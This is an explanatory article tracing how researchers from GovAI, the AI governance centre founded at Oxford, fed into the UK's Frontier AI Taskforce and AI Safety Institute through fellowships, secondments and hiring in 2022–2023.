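# Oxford AI governance researchers in the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

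## The Oxford centre and the three UK bodies it is linked to

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research and training organisation that studies how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence. It began at the University of Oxford, left in 2021 and moved its office to London in 2025. During 2023 the UK government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce to work on the most advanced AI systems, hosted an international summit on their risks and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Some people who did this work had held posts or three-month fellowships at GovAI, which also lent staff to the ministry in charge.

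That ministry is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The team inside it began in spring 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce ("the Taskforce"). In November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, which is now the AI Security Institute. The abbreviation AISI fits both names.

Since 2023, the UK government has used the term "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Model evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, including anything dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

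People have used "Oxford" to mean a university institute, a charity with an office in the same city, and the university's ordinary departments. How much of the government's speed in 2023 came from people with an Oxford background depends a good deal on which of these are counted.

### From a philosophy institute to a charity

GovAI grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, such as what might end it. FHI was initially set up for three years but ran for nineteen. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that in the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills.

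AI became prominent at FHI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a loss on that scale), and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. By then FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, and AI governance followed as a second line of work. Sandberg says FHI habitually picked up neglected topics, showed that progress on them was possible, and let them go once others had taken them up. AI governance fits that description well, although GovAI's exit was less planned than the description suggests.

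GovAI's starting date moves between 2016 and 2018 depending on where one looks, and each date refers to something real. On its website GovAI sets out the order of events:

- 2016: a research group on the global politics of AI starts at Yale University.
- 2017: the Governance of AI Program starts at Oxford.
- 2018: Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founds GovAI as part of FHI.

GovAI isn't consistent about which of these it counts from. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director, Ben Garfinkel, writes that GovAI began ten years ago, which is true only if one counts from the Yale group. Garfinkel was a founding member of that group, so the choice is natural. The Oxford part of GovAI's history goes back no further than 2017.

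GovAI left the university after Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company. It explained the decision in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The university would not let Dafoe hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his Oxford one, so the group chose to become an independent nonprofit. GovAI also said that independence would mean much less administration, and that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in the forum's reference pages, dates the break to June 2021.

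GovAI was under another pressure to leave, which it did not mention in its post. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) disclosed in a closing statement that the Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university, had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020. GovAI probably could not have grown as it did over the next few years under such a freeze. The freeze's role in the departure is an inference, and the cause on record is Dafoe's job. Leaving did, however, let GovAI raise money and hire freely, which FHI was never able to do again.

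When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, its office was in the same Oxford building as FHI. Garfinkel, by then GovAI's acting director, was still a Research Fellow at FHI, where he ran the AI governance team. Dafoe stayed on as GovAI's president and adviser while working at DeepMind. The Centre for Effective Altruism, another tenant of the building, acted for a time as GovAI's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that provides the legal and financial structure for a project that does not yet have its own.

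The GovAI fellowships that matter most for the events of 2023 took place in Oxford but not at the university. The Seasonal Fellowship is a three-month research placement for people new to the field. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) reports 12 participants in 2022 and 24 in 2023. They worked with a charity, and the fellowship did not make them members of the university, so it is wrong to call them "Oxford University researchers" unless they held a separate university post. The label does fit people who worked at GovAI before the summer of 2021, when its staff were still part of FHI.

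In late 2023, around the time the government was opening its new AI institute, the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, describes how a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website that day. In a brief public comment, the university called the decision "difficult", thanked the researchers and expected people elsewhere in Oxford to continue working on the subject, but gave no reason for the decision. A forum post, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, reproduces the comment from the philosophy blog Daily Nous. GovAI had left the university nearly three years earlier, so the closure ended its last institutional tie to FHI but did not threaten its own work.

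In April 2025 GovAI left the city as well and moved to King's Cross in London, with a launch party on 5 June. In its report for that year, GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. This refers to independence from Effective Ventures, the charity that had become its fiscal sponsor and that GovAI set out to leave in 2024. GovAI had already become independent of Oxford in 2021.

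### One government team, four names

The UK government first announced its Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). In the government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the prime minister and the technology secretary promised the money as start-up funding, on top of £900 million for computing power in that year's budget. A foundation model is an AI system trained on a very large body of data that people can then put to many uses; the government's examples were ChatGPT and Google Bard. By comparison, GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023.

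In Akin Gump's summary of the April plan, the Taskforce would develop "safe and reliable" models to rival ChatGPT, give Britain "sovereign" capabilities, and help to transform health care and education. Had the Taskforce kept to that plan, it would mainly have needed engineers who could train large models, and AI governance researchers would have had much less to offer.

In June the government named Ian Hogarth, a tech entrepreneur, as chair of the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, still talked about growth and better public services, but he now also spoke of a duty to future generations to see that AI develops safely. Hogarth linked his appointment to the coming summit on AI safety.

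The government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. It reported the change in a written ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, which also set out its aims for the summit, including finding areas for joint research on AI safety and on ways to evaluate what models can do. The new name shifted the emphasis from a technology that Britain wanted to have to the most advanced models, nearly all of which belonged to American companies, and whether they were safe. The Taskforce kept its £100 million and its chair. The same statement repeats the aim of adopting AI, but the kind of expert the Taskforce needed had changed within five months.

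The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to GovAI, twenty-eight countries took part, and the risks discussed ranged from misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The summit produced a joint text, the Bletchley Declaration. There the government also announced the AI Safety Institute, the first national body of its kind, which would take over from the Taskforce. The announcement came a little over six months after the Taskforce's first £100 million.

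The Labour government that took office in 2024 made the last change of name. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out a new emphasis on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team to work alongside the Home Office. This emphasis explicitly excludes bias and freedom of speech. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change. That is a little hard to reconcile with the new emphasis, but Hogarth, who was still the chair, argued that the focus had been on security from the start.

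Anyone tracing careers can treat the Taskforce and AISI as one continuous employer. Someone who joined in the early summer of 2023 and stayed would have seen its name change three times in less than two years. Biographies tend to use whichever name is current, so "AI Security Institute" on a profile can easily refer to work from before 2025.

### Who counts as coming from Oxford

The Oxford connection can look large or small depending on who is included, so the count here keeps three groups of people separate.

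1. **GovAI alumni** held a paid post or completed a fellowship at GovAI, or at its predecessor programme at FHI.
2. **Affiliates and co-authors** appear on GovAI's list of associates or wrote a paper with its staff, but never had a post or a fellowship there.
3. **Oxford academics from other departments** worked for the university and not for GovAI. The computer scientist Yarin Gal and the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield are the main examples.

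The second group is large, so a careless count goes wrong there. At its relaunch GovAI named a core team of ten, including Dafoe as president, and 18 affiliates. Including co-authors makes the group larger still. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that argued for regulating the most capable models, has 24 authors, and GovAI claims only that "several" of its researchers were among them. People who write a paper together probably know each other, but co-authorship is poor evidence that one trained the other.

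People who fit two groups are classed by their paid post or fellowship. This matters most for Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, because she is the most senior person on the whole route and a rule based only on current labels would leave her out. GovAI's *Team* page lists her as an affiliate, as did the relaunch announcement, but the page also credits her with helping to co-found and lead GovAI, so she belongs with the alumni.

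The order of jobs matters as well. John Lidiard supported AISI's evaluations of how people might misuse AI while working in government. His GovAI profile, *John Lidiard*, places that work before his year-long visiting post there as a Research Scholar, and he only joined GovAI in 2025. Because he moved from government to GovAI, his career can't help explain how the government found its staff in 2023. He also has an Oxford degree, but that doesn't place him in any of the three groups. Oxford has educated a large share of the British civil service, so we would learn almost nothing about AI by counting its graduates.

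GovAI wrote in its report on 2023 that former fellows had taken full-time roles at AISI, but it didn't say who or how many. It built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers only later, as it mentions in its report for 2025. Counting the fellows for 2023 therefore requires identifying each one individually.

The number of senior people in the Taskforce and AISI who came from Oxford depends on what counts as coming from Oxford. Leung, Gal and Summerfield, for example, have all held senior posts in the Taskforce or AISI, and all three have ties to Oxford. Only Leung is a GovAI alumna, while Gal and Summerfield were academics in other departments of the university. Gal and Summerfield joined government directly from Oxford, but Leung had worked at OpenAI in between.

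## How the fellowships and research posts trained people

Jade Leung belongs to a first generation who learned the subject before GovAI had a regular training programme. Some of them took doctorates or research posts at Oxford and learned as they worked out the field. Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, moved to Oxford for a doctorate in international relations, and held a research post at FHI. Others learned management. GovAI lists its chief of staff, Georg Arndt, as a former FHI project manager. GovAI's staff biographies cover jobs and degrees but not how much supervision people received, so it is hard to tell how much of this was training rather than ordinary employment. Leung co-founded GovAI, so her career is not evidence of how well its later fellowships worked.

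### Three months as a Seasonal Fellow

The Seasonal Fellowship grew from a cohort of four people with, in GovAI's words, "very little structure". Emma Bluemke, who managed research at GovAI for about two years, turned it into a larger programme with regular question-and-answer sessions, career advice and some hands-on policy work.

A fellow's main task was a supervised research project on AI governance. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* gives the clearest account of the order of work, though it describes a later edition in Washington. GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its own team or its wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring AI policy, then settle on a research proposal with the supervisor's help. They have about ten weeks left to produce a report, journal article, op-ed or blog post for readers who work on AI policy, and a coordinator advises on which of these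 would be most useful. The Oxford cohorts of 2022 and 2023 followed the same basic structure, though the fixed two-week start may be newer.

In ten weeks, a fellow could write a useful policy paper and find out who worked on what, but had very little time to learn how to test a language model for dangerous abilities, a skill the Taskforce came to need. Fellows who later did this testing had probably learned the technical side elsewhere.

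GovAI has since brought the fellowship closer to government. In summer 2026 it piloted an Applied Track, on which fellows take up projects other than research. GovAI names AISI among the organisations that have submitted projects, so a fellow can now spend three months on something the institute wants done, which was not an option in 2023.

The early fellows were mostly at the start of their careers. They came from a variety of disciplines, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022). Some spent the three months on topics entirely new to them, and others extended work they had already begun. GovAI described both of its 2023 cohorts in nearly the same words. By 2024 the programme was also open to established professionals who were new to AI governance, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* (2024).

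Competition for places changed even more than the intake did. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 670 applicants for 2023 and 9,700 for 2024, or roughly 28 applicants per place in 2023 and 270 in 2024. Garfinkel writes in the report that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years, which means fewer than a hundred people applied in his starting year, around 2021.

For a 2026 cohort, applicants made a written submission and took an automated assessment. Those who passed did a paid work test from home and then had an interview. GovAI looked for relevant expertise, good work, judgement and fit with the team. The 2022 fellows would not have gone through the same process, because the programme had too few applicants to need it.

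### A year as a Research Scholar

The Research Scholar post lasts a year and is much less structured. Scholars can do policy, social science or technical research, advise policymakers, or start a project of their own. GovAI says it aims to give them the freedom and support to build expertise and contacts while doing useful work. Some have spent part of the year on secondment, or temporary loan, to a government department or an international body.

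Scholars also tended to arrive with more experience. GovAI listed nine in May 2024, three of whom had worked for governments: Leonie Koessler for the German government, Claire Dennis as a US diplomat, and Oliver Ritchie at the UK Treasury, where he had advised ministers. Alan Chan was in the last year of a doctorate in machine learning. Peter Wills had clerked at the Supreme Court of Canada. Ben Clifford, who worked with the UK government on the Bletchley summit and AISI, had founded a start-up and run sales teams. For people like these, a year at GovAI was mainly a way to apply existing skills to a new subject.

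Lennart Heim is the clearest example of GovAI training someone from fellow to staff researcher. He joined as a Winter Fellow "with limited experience", as GovAI puts it, then became a Research Scholar before joining the staff. He studied compute governance, or how governments might steer AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Computing hardware suits this purpose because it is physical and countable, and because few companies make the most advanced chips.

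Heim wrote or co-wrote at least twelve of the roughly 60 papers, policy submissions and articles that GovAI lists for January 2023 to March 2024. One of the papers proposes that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should have to check who their customers are, much as banks do. GovAI says that policymakers regularly sought his advice and that he became a leading figure in the field within two years.

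In early 2024 Heim left to lead a team on technical governance at RAND, an American research organisation. GovAI calls him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training, and he may not be typical, since organisations advertise their best cases. The three-month fellowship was the smallest part of his time at GovAI. Most of what made him useful to governments came during the longer posts, which most fellows never held. His case shows what the programme could do for a beginner, but because he went to RAND, it isn't an example of the route into the Taskforce or AISI.

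### Size and cost

The programme was much smaller when the Taskforce was hiring than it later became. The figures below come from GovAI's annual reports, and a dash marks a year with no reported number.

| Year | Seasonal Fellows | Applications | Research Scholars | Spending by the whole organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 13 (to spring 2024) | $3.9 million |
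| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 14 | $6.07 million |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 15 | $11.9 million |

GovAI planned for 37 fellows in 2024 and hosted 36. Garfinkel's introduction to the GovAI report for 2025 gives 74 fellows for that year, but the chapter on training gives 81. Part of the growth came from adding a third cohort, in Washington. For 2026, GovAI expected about 100 fellows and 18 to 20 Scholars.

More than half of the people in the fellowship column are from 2025, while the 2022 and 2023 cohorts total 36 people. Anyone who judges the events of 2023 by the current size and prestige of GovAI's programme will overrate the part it could have played.

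This growth also put pressure on supervision. GovAI expected to need more supervisors from outside its own staff in 2024 and later reported that it had found them. Its research team, which grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, could hardly have supervised 81 fellows alone. The 2022 fellows probably spent more time with GovAI's senior researchers than later fellows did.

These accounts don show the cost of training one fellow, because the same money also paid for GovAI's research. In 2023, GovAI spent $2.5 million on staff and contractors, $1.1 million on overheads and $200,000 on travel and venues. Dividing the total by 24 gives about $160,000 a head, but this is not a meaningful estimate of the cost of training. GovAI's staff costs for 2024 and 2025 include fellows' pay.

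The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Other large donations in 2023 came from the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor. In spring 2024 GovAI was about to secure a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for two years. This reliance on one funder has drawn objections, and GovAI itself wanted a wider range of donors. It planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024 and was still planning to a year later.

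### Where the fellows went

GovAI says that fellows took full-time jobs at AISI, at the think tanks RAND and the AI Now Institute, and at the AI companies Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It wrote this in spring 2024, so some of those who joined AISI may have arrived after the rush of 2023. GovAI reports that some 2024 fellows went to DSIT, the European Union's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce, and it lists AISI again as a destination for 2025 fellows. The later reports are no more specific than the first about who joined AISI.

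Any Seasonal Fellows who joined the Taskforce in 2023 must have come from the 36 people in the 2022 and 2023 cohorts, or from the few who were fellows before that. Think tanks and AI companies were hiring from the same small group, so the number who joined the Taskforce can't have been large. If GovAI's fellowships helped the Taskforce move quickly, they did so through a few well-placed people.

Research Scholars seem to have reached AISI later. GovAI highlights three from the first cohort, none of whom had gone into the UK government: one led a team at the think tank Demos, one headed a workstream at RAND (almost certainly Heim) and one founded an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers. AISI first appears among the Scholars' destinations in GovAI's report for 2025. These destinations don't cover the work that Scholars such as Clifford did with the government while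 still at GovAI.

GovAI also reports that about 60% of its alumni have settled into a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including technical AI safety. This is a good result for a three-month programme, but GovAI does not break the figure down by cohort or employer.

The best outside evidence comes from Christopher Clay, who went through LinkedIn profiles by hand for *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?* He collected 647 profiles of people who had done, or were still doing, one of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, and 118 of them were from GovAI. Of those 118:

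- 15 had done another fellowship beforehand;
- 12 did another one afterwards;
- 24 had done at least one other fellowship in all, or about a fifth.

People move regularly between GovAI and similar programmes. Counting both directions, Clay found 13 direct moves between GovAI and ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and nine between GovAI and IAPS, which runs a fellowship in AI policy.

Clay could count only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. His coverage of GovAI may be better. Its cohorts from 2022 to 2025 total 153 people, so the 118 profiles would be about three-quarters of them, unless some belong to earlier fellows or people who held other posts. The missing alumni may well differ from those he counted. A commenter on Clay's post suspected that people who leave the field stop listing a fellowship that means little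 to their new employers, and that some senior people remove it too.

Clay also estimates that around 80% of alumni across the nine fellowships still work in AI safety. He made this preliminary estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as AI safety, and he calls it directional. It is broadly consistent with GovAI's 60%, since "AI safety" is a wider category than longer-term jobs in AI governance. Neither figure shows how many alumni work in government, and Clay found that most of those still in the field worked for nonprofits.

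### Training or selection

A high share of alumni in AI governance jobs would be equally likely whether the fellowship turned beginners into experts or GovAI picked people who were heading for those jobs anyway.

Some of the people GovAI has taken owed much of their value to earlier work. Calvin Duff had built neural networks at a NASA research centre, then spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a posting as vice consul in Hong Kong, so he already knew how government works when he came to GovAI. According to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, he did a Winter Fellowship there, studying how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. He went on to a senior fellowship at IAPS, so both organisations can count him among their fellows.

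Duff belongs to a later, more experienced intake than the fellows who could have joined the Taskforce. GovAI was turning away far fewer people in 2022, but I doubt that selection mattered less then, because the applicants had already selected themselves.

Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, hardly anyone would have come across a small Oxford charity offering three months of research on AI governance unless they were already interested in the subject.

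Clay's data point somewhat the other way. Only about one in eight of the GovAI fellows he found had done another AI safety fellowship first, and he concludes that fellowships mostly draw people from outside the field's usual circles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people are less likely to list a junior programme on LinkedIn than a prestigious one, and someone can be deeply involved in the field without having done a fellowship.

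In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, reported in the *Annual Report 2024*, the average respondent thought the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. The second figure is close to unusable, because impact has no unit and respondents had to guess what they would have done without the fellowship. Alumni also tend to be generous in crediting these programmes. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, for example, a 2024 fellow writes that the programme "significantly accelerated" their professional development. If someone has done both fellowships, both may be credited with the same acceleration.

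Much of the benefit may have come from meeting people. GovAI alumni said the wider professional network had contributed a great deal to their later careers. The pattern is similar at MATS, a larger fellowship for technical safety research. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 63% of participants had met a research collaborator through the programme, while 8% of alumni said it had made their publication "much higher" in quality. A fellowship that works mainly through introductions can change where people work without teaching them much, and it would affect government hiring by letting officials know whom to contact.

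A fair test would compare applicants GovAI narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, and see where both groups were two years later. GovAI's published outcomes cover only the people it accepted. With 9,700 applicants in 2024, there should be plenty of narrowly rejected people to follow, but the 2022 groups would be too small to settle much. Clay also leaves the question open, and says several people who run fellowships badly want the answer.

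The evidence so far suggests that GovAI mostly chose people who were already inclined towards the field and helped them enter it sooner by giving them a subject, a supervisor and contacts. The alumni's own estimate that the fellowship put them a year ahead fits this, since it implies that the typical respondent would have made the same progress without it, only later. The Taskforce became AISI in well under a year, so a researcher who entered the field a year later would have missed the Taskforce.

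## Lending researchers to government departments, 2021 to 2023

GovAI researchers could also work in government on secondment, without leaving GovAI. Markus Anderljung, now one of its most senior researchers, spent part of 2022 in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. In 2023 GovAI lent staff to DSIT. These loans are the most direct but least documented link between the two organisations.

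### How a secondment works

A person on secondment keeps their job at a home organisation while working for a host. Under the usual terms, set out in the Civil Service's guidance to applicants, the secondee stays on the home organisation's contract and payroll, and normally in its pension scheme, while the host department reimburses the cost, including national insurance and pension contributions. According to Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026), the department also pays VAT, because for tax purposes it is buying a service.

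The two organisations can negotiate other terms, and GovAI has not said who paid for the researchers it lent. Its summary of its 2023 finances mentions $4.2 million drawn from donations and no payment from the government, though a summary could easily leave out a small reimbursement. If the government reimbursed nothing, GovAI's donors were paying for some of the ministry's staff.

The department decides what the secondee works on, regardless of who pays. Secondees support the government of the day, so a researcher on loan may have to draft a policy they would have argued against at their home institution. Under the Welsh Government (2026) policy, a government line manager has to get approval for the loan, confirm the budget covers salary and travel, and make sure the loan follows the rules.

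Secondees go through the same pre-appointment checks as any new civil servant, plus any security checks the role requires. Both organisations also check for conflicts of interest. A secondee's access to information then depends on the job, and GovAI has not disclosed what clearance its secondees held. A secondment can last from several months to two years.

Secondments are faster than ordinary recruitment mainly because of a legal exemption. Departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, which means advertising the job and choosing among the applicants on merit. The rules exempt secondments of up to two years, as the template agreement in Law Insider's *Appendix 2* (2020) explains, so an official who already knows the right person can ask for them by name. The department also doesn't have to put the person on its own contract or move their pension. It still has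 to run the checks and negotiate an agreement, so the process can take a while.

When a department doesn't advertise, it mostly borrows people it has heard of or people an intermediary finds for it. Anderson describes the second route in *Managing The Public Record in The Digital Era*. As a doctoral student at Southampton, he spent three paid months with a tiny Cabinet Office team that worked on digital records. His university's policy office had arranged the placement with the Cabinet Office's Open Innovation Team.

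The Institute for Government, a think tank, cites seven government commitments since 1988 to increase the number of these loans. Borrowing a researcher from GovAI was therefore ordinary for a department, even if the subject was unusual.

### The 2021 strategy came first

The UK Government included long-term AI risk in its *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, before either of the advisers discussed below is known to have worked for the government. The strategy was a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower", and most of it concerned investment, skills and adoption.

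The strategy also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of mental work rather than one narrow task. The government conceded that AGI might sound like science fiction, but said that worry about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field. It promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with what people want. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the passage at once and quoted its key sentences under *UK's new 10 year National AI Strategy released today*.

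The strategy gave the Office for AI, a small policy unit, the job of coordinating work across government to assess long-term risks. Part of that job was to evaluate how much technical expertise the government had.

The passage was a small part of the strategy. It came in a section at the end, and the main concerns were bias, transparency and jobs (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow*, their history of British AI regulation, also traces ministers' interest in extreme risks further back. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed straight away.

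Anderljung's secondment in 2022 came too late to shape the strategy, which was published in September 2021. Oxford researchers could still have influenced it in other ways. Ord, from FHI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, welcomed the strategy in a joint statement and singled out its call for rigorous thinking about longer-term challenges, but they might have written the same statement without having advised on the text.

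In 2022, regulation was the part of the strategy that advisers could still affect. In the strategy's governance chapter, the UK Government promised a white paper, a formal statement of policy, for early 2022. It was considering removing some existing rules, leaving AI to each sector's regulators, or adding principles that would apply across all sectors.

### Two advisers in the Cabinet Office

GovAI dates Anderljung's secondment to 2022 and gives his title as Senior Policy Specialist. He had previously been GovAI's deputy director and is a co-author of the history quoted above. He advised on "the UK's regulatory approach to AI", according to his profile at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow. His published biographies don't give the months, his team or the name of any document he worked on.

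Markus Anderljung gave an interview after the secondment, and the highlights in *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape* deal with policy in general. He argues that a proposal is hard to push through if it only makes sense to people who expect very powerful AI within about 20 years, and he recommends finding measures that people with different expectations can support. He also recommends that anyone trying to influence AI companies start from a problem the companies already have or will soon have. He doesn't say he learned any of this in the Cabinet Office, though it would be sensible advice for anyone drafting policy in a government that cared mainly about growth.

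Jonas Schuett, a lawyer who now leads GovAI's work on risk management, advised the government on the same subject. His profile on the OECD's AI site gives his title as Expert Advisor (Artificial Intelligence) at the Cabinet Office. GovAI says he advised the government before joining its staff, so by its account GovAI did not lend him out.

*Jonas Schuett*, a page on the career-history website The Org, dates his government work to early 2022 but lists him at GovAI from October 2021. It also lists several GovAI roles, including research affiliate, so he may have had a looser tie there before he took a staff job. Sites like this often run different roles together, so I would trust GovAI on the order. Even if The Org is right about October, having some connection to GovAI when he advised the government would not make that work a secondment.

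According to The Org, which is also the only source for Schuett's team, he worked with the Office for AI and the Brexit Opportunities Unit. The unit was a new Cabinet Office team that supported the minister Lord Frost. The government's recruitment notice, *Search for head of the new Brexit Opportunities Unit begins*, describes its purpose as using Brexit to boost growth, innovation and competition. Anderljung may have worked there too, since he worked on the same subject in the same department and year, but no published source confirms it.

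### What the government published in 2022 and 2023

In July 2022 the government published its main statement on AI regulation that year, a policy paper called "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the government asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures. It also planned to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself.

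This is nearly the opposite of what Anderljung argued a year later as first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which called for regulating the models themselves. If he argued for that inside the Cabinet Office, he didn't persuade the government. He may also have come to that view later, or have helped with the policy he was given, as secondees are expected to. We don't know the months of his secondment, so we can't tell whether he had arrived by July.

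In the paper, the government did say it would explore whether it needed new institutions to oversee AI as a whole and "anticipate future challenges". Someone from GovAI could have suggested that line, but so could any official who had noticed that several regulators were dealing with the same technology.

The promised white paper was more than a year late. Johnson resigned in the summer of 2022, and his successor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days. When the white paper appeared in March 2023, under Rishi Sunak, the government's position on regulation had hardly changed, whatever advice the Cabinet Office had received in 2022. The government still focused on the use of AI. It acknowledged that systems like ChatGPT deserved careful attention, but called specific rules for them "premature".

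The government changed course on safety over the next three months. Ritchie and colleagues attribute the change to public events: the success of ChatGPT, two open letters about the dangers of AI, and a meeting in May between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They don't mention Anderljung's secondment, although he co-wrote the account. The omission doesn't prove that his work had no effect, since former secondees have reasons to be discreet. Still, these are GovAI's own researchers, and GovAI does not usually hide its influence.

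### The loans to DSIT in 2023

The next loans came when the government had begun to set up AI projects quickly. In its report for 2023, GovAI says it wrote "a number of memos" for UK policymakers and supported DSIT with "implementation capacity through secondments". This means people to plan work, draft papers and keep projects on schedule, so DSIT seems to have needed more staff for plans it already had. GovAI mentions the loans alongside the Bletchley summit and AISI, both of which needed a lot of this work.

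GovAI does not say who it lent, how many people it lent, or for how long, and DSIT does not appear to have published these details either. GovAI writes "secondments" in the plural, so there were at least two, though one person could have gone twice. Its whole team, including operations, was 25 people in May 2024, so it could have spared a handful at most.

Ben Clifford, the Research Scholar who worked with the government on the summit and AISI, is the most likely candidate. He also managed the project behind the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which involved thirty countries and was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. His project management experience would suit a secondment focused on implementation, but GovAI never calls his work a secondment.

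DSIT borrowed researchers from other research bodies too. According to his London School of Economics staff profile, Christopher Thomas was a senior policy adviser in the ministry while he was at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, through a government scheme called the Expert Exchange Programme. His case is easier to follow than GovAI's because his profile lists both the job and the scheme.

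Staff loans to DSIT can go unnoticed until someone looks for them. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that two institutes and the technology company Faculty had placed staff in the department. GovAI at least disclosed that it had made such loans.

### What the loans left behind

When a secondment ends, the department keeps only what the researcher wrote, what they taught colleagues, and a contact its staff are used to calling. The home organisation regains someone who knows how government makes decisions. One academic seconded to a DSIT body told the Civil Service that she had learned how officials use scientific evidence in policy.

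The best evidence of the loans' effects concerns contacts, and it comes from GovAI. GovAI says its work with UK policymakers in 2023 also allowed it to take part in Britain's international efforts, and it later spoke at the summit. But it doesn't separate the effect of the loans from that of the memos, and it might have been invited anyway because it had studied AI governance for years.

Any drafts remain private. GovAI lists seven pieces of formal policy advice for January 2023 to March 2024. Six went to American bodies, and the seventh was a response to a British government review of computing power. Since GovAI also says it advised UK policymakers extensively, most of that advice must have reached them through unpublished memos, conversations and people on loan. Outsiders therefore can't compare what GovAI recommended with what ministers did.

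GovAI clearly has people who know government procedure, but it gained much of that knowledge by taking on former officials such as Oliver Ritchie and, later, John Lidiard. Anderljung's time in the Cabinet Office must have helped when he went on to lead GovAI's policy team, though he was already senior at GovAI before he left for government.

The government gained less from the 2022 work. It had said in 2021 that it would examine its own technical expertise, but almost two years later DSIT, the ministry responsible for AI, had very little. Ian Hogarth recalled in a UK Government progress report that when he took over the Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Anderljung and Schuett had advised a different department on regulation, and their work was not the kind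 that would produce a team of AI engineers.

The earlier work could still have mattered through the contacts it created, which a staff count would not show. Officials who had worked with Anderljung in 2022 would have known whom to call in 2023, when they needed help within weeks and could borrow people without a hiring competition. This is the most plausible way the first loan could have led to the later ones, but no official has publicly described such a call.

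## How the Taskforce recruited its staff in 2023

When Ian Hogarth took over the Taskforce in late June 2023, it had £100 million, one researcher and about eighteen weeks until the Bletchley summit. He described the hiring that followed in two progress reports, published on 7 September and on 30 October, two days before the summit (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In them he names 20 people who worked for the Taskforce, advised it or belonged to one of its partner organisations. Only one of the 20, Jade Leung, is a GovAI alumna.

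### The people in charge

Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. When the UK government announced his appointment, it cited his connections across the AI industry. The post was unpaid and he did it on top of his day job, as he told a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records his answers, which are the fullest first-hand account of the hiring from the time.

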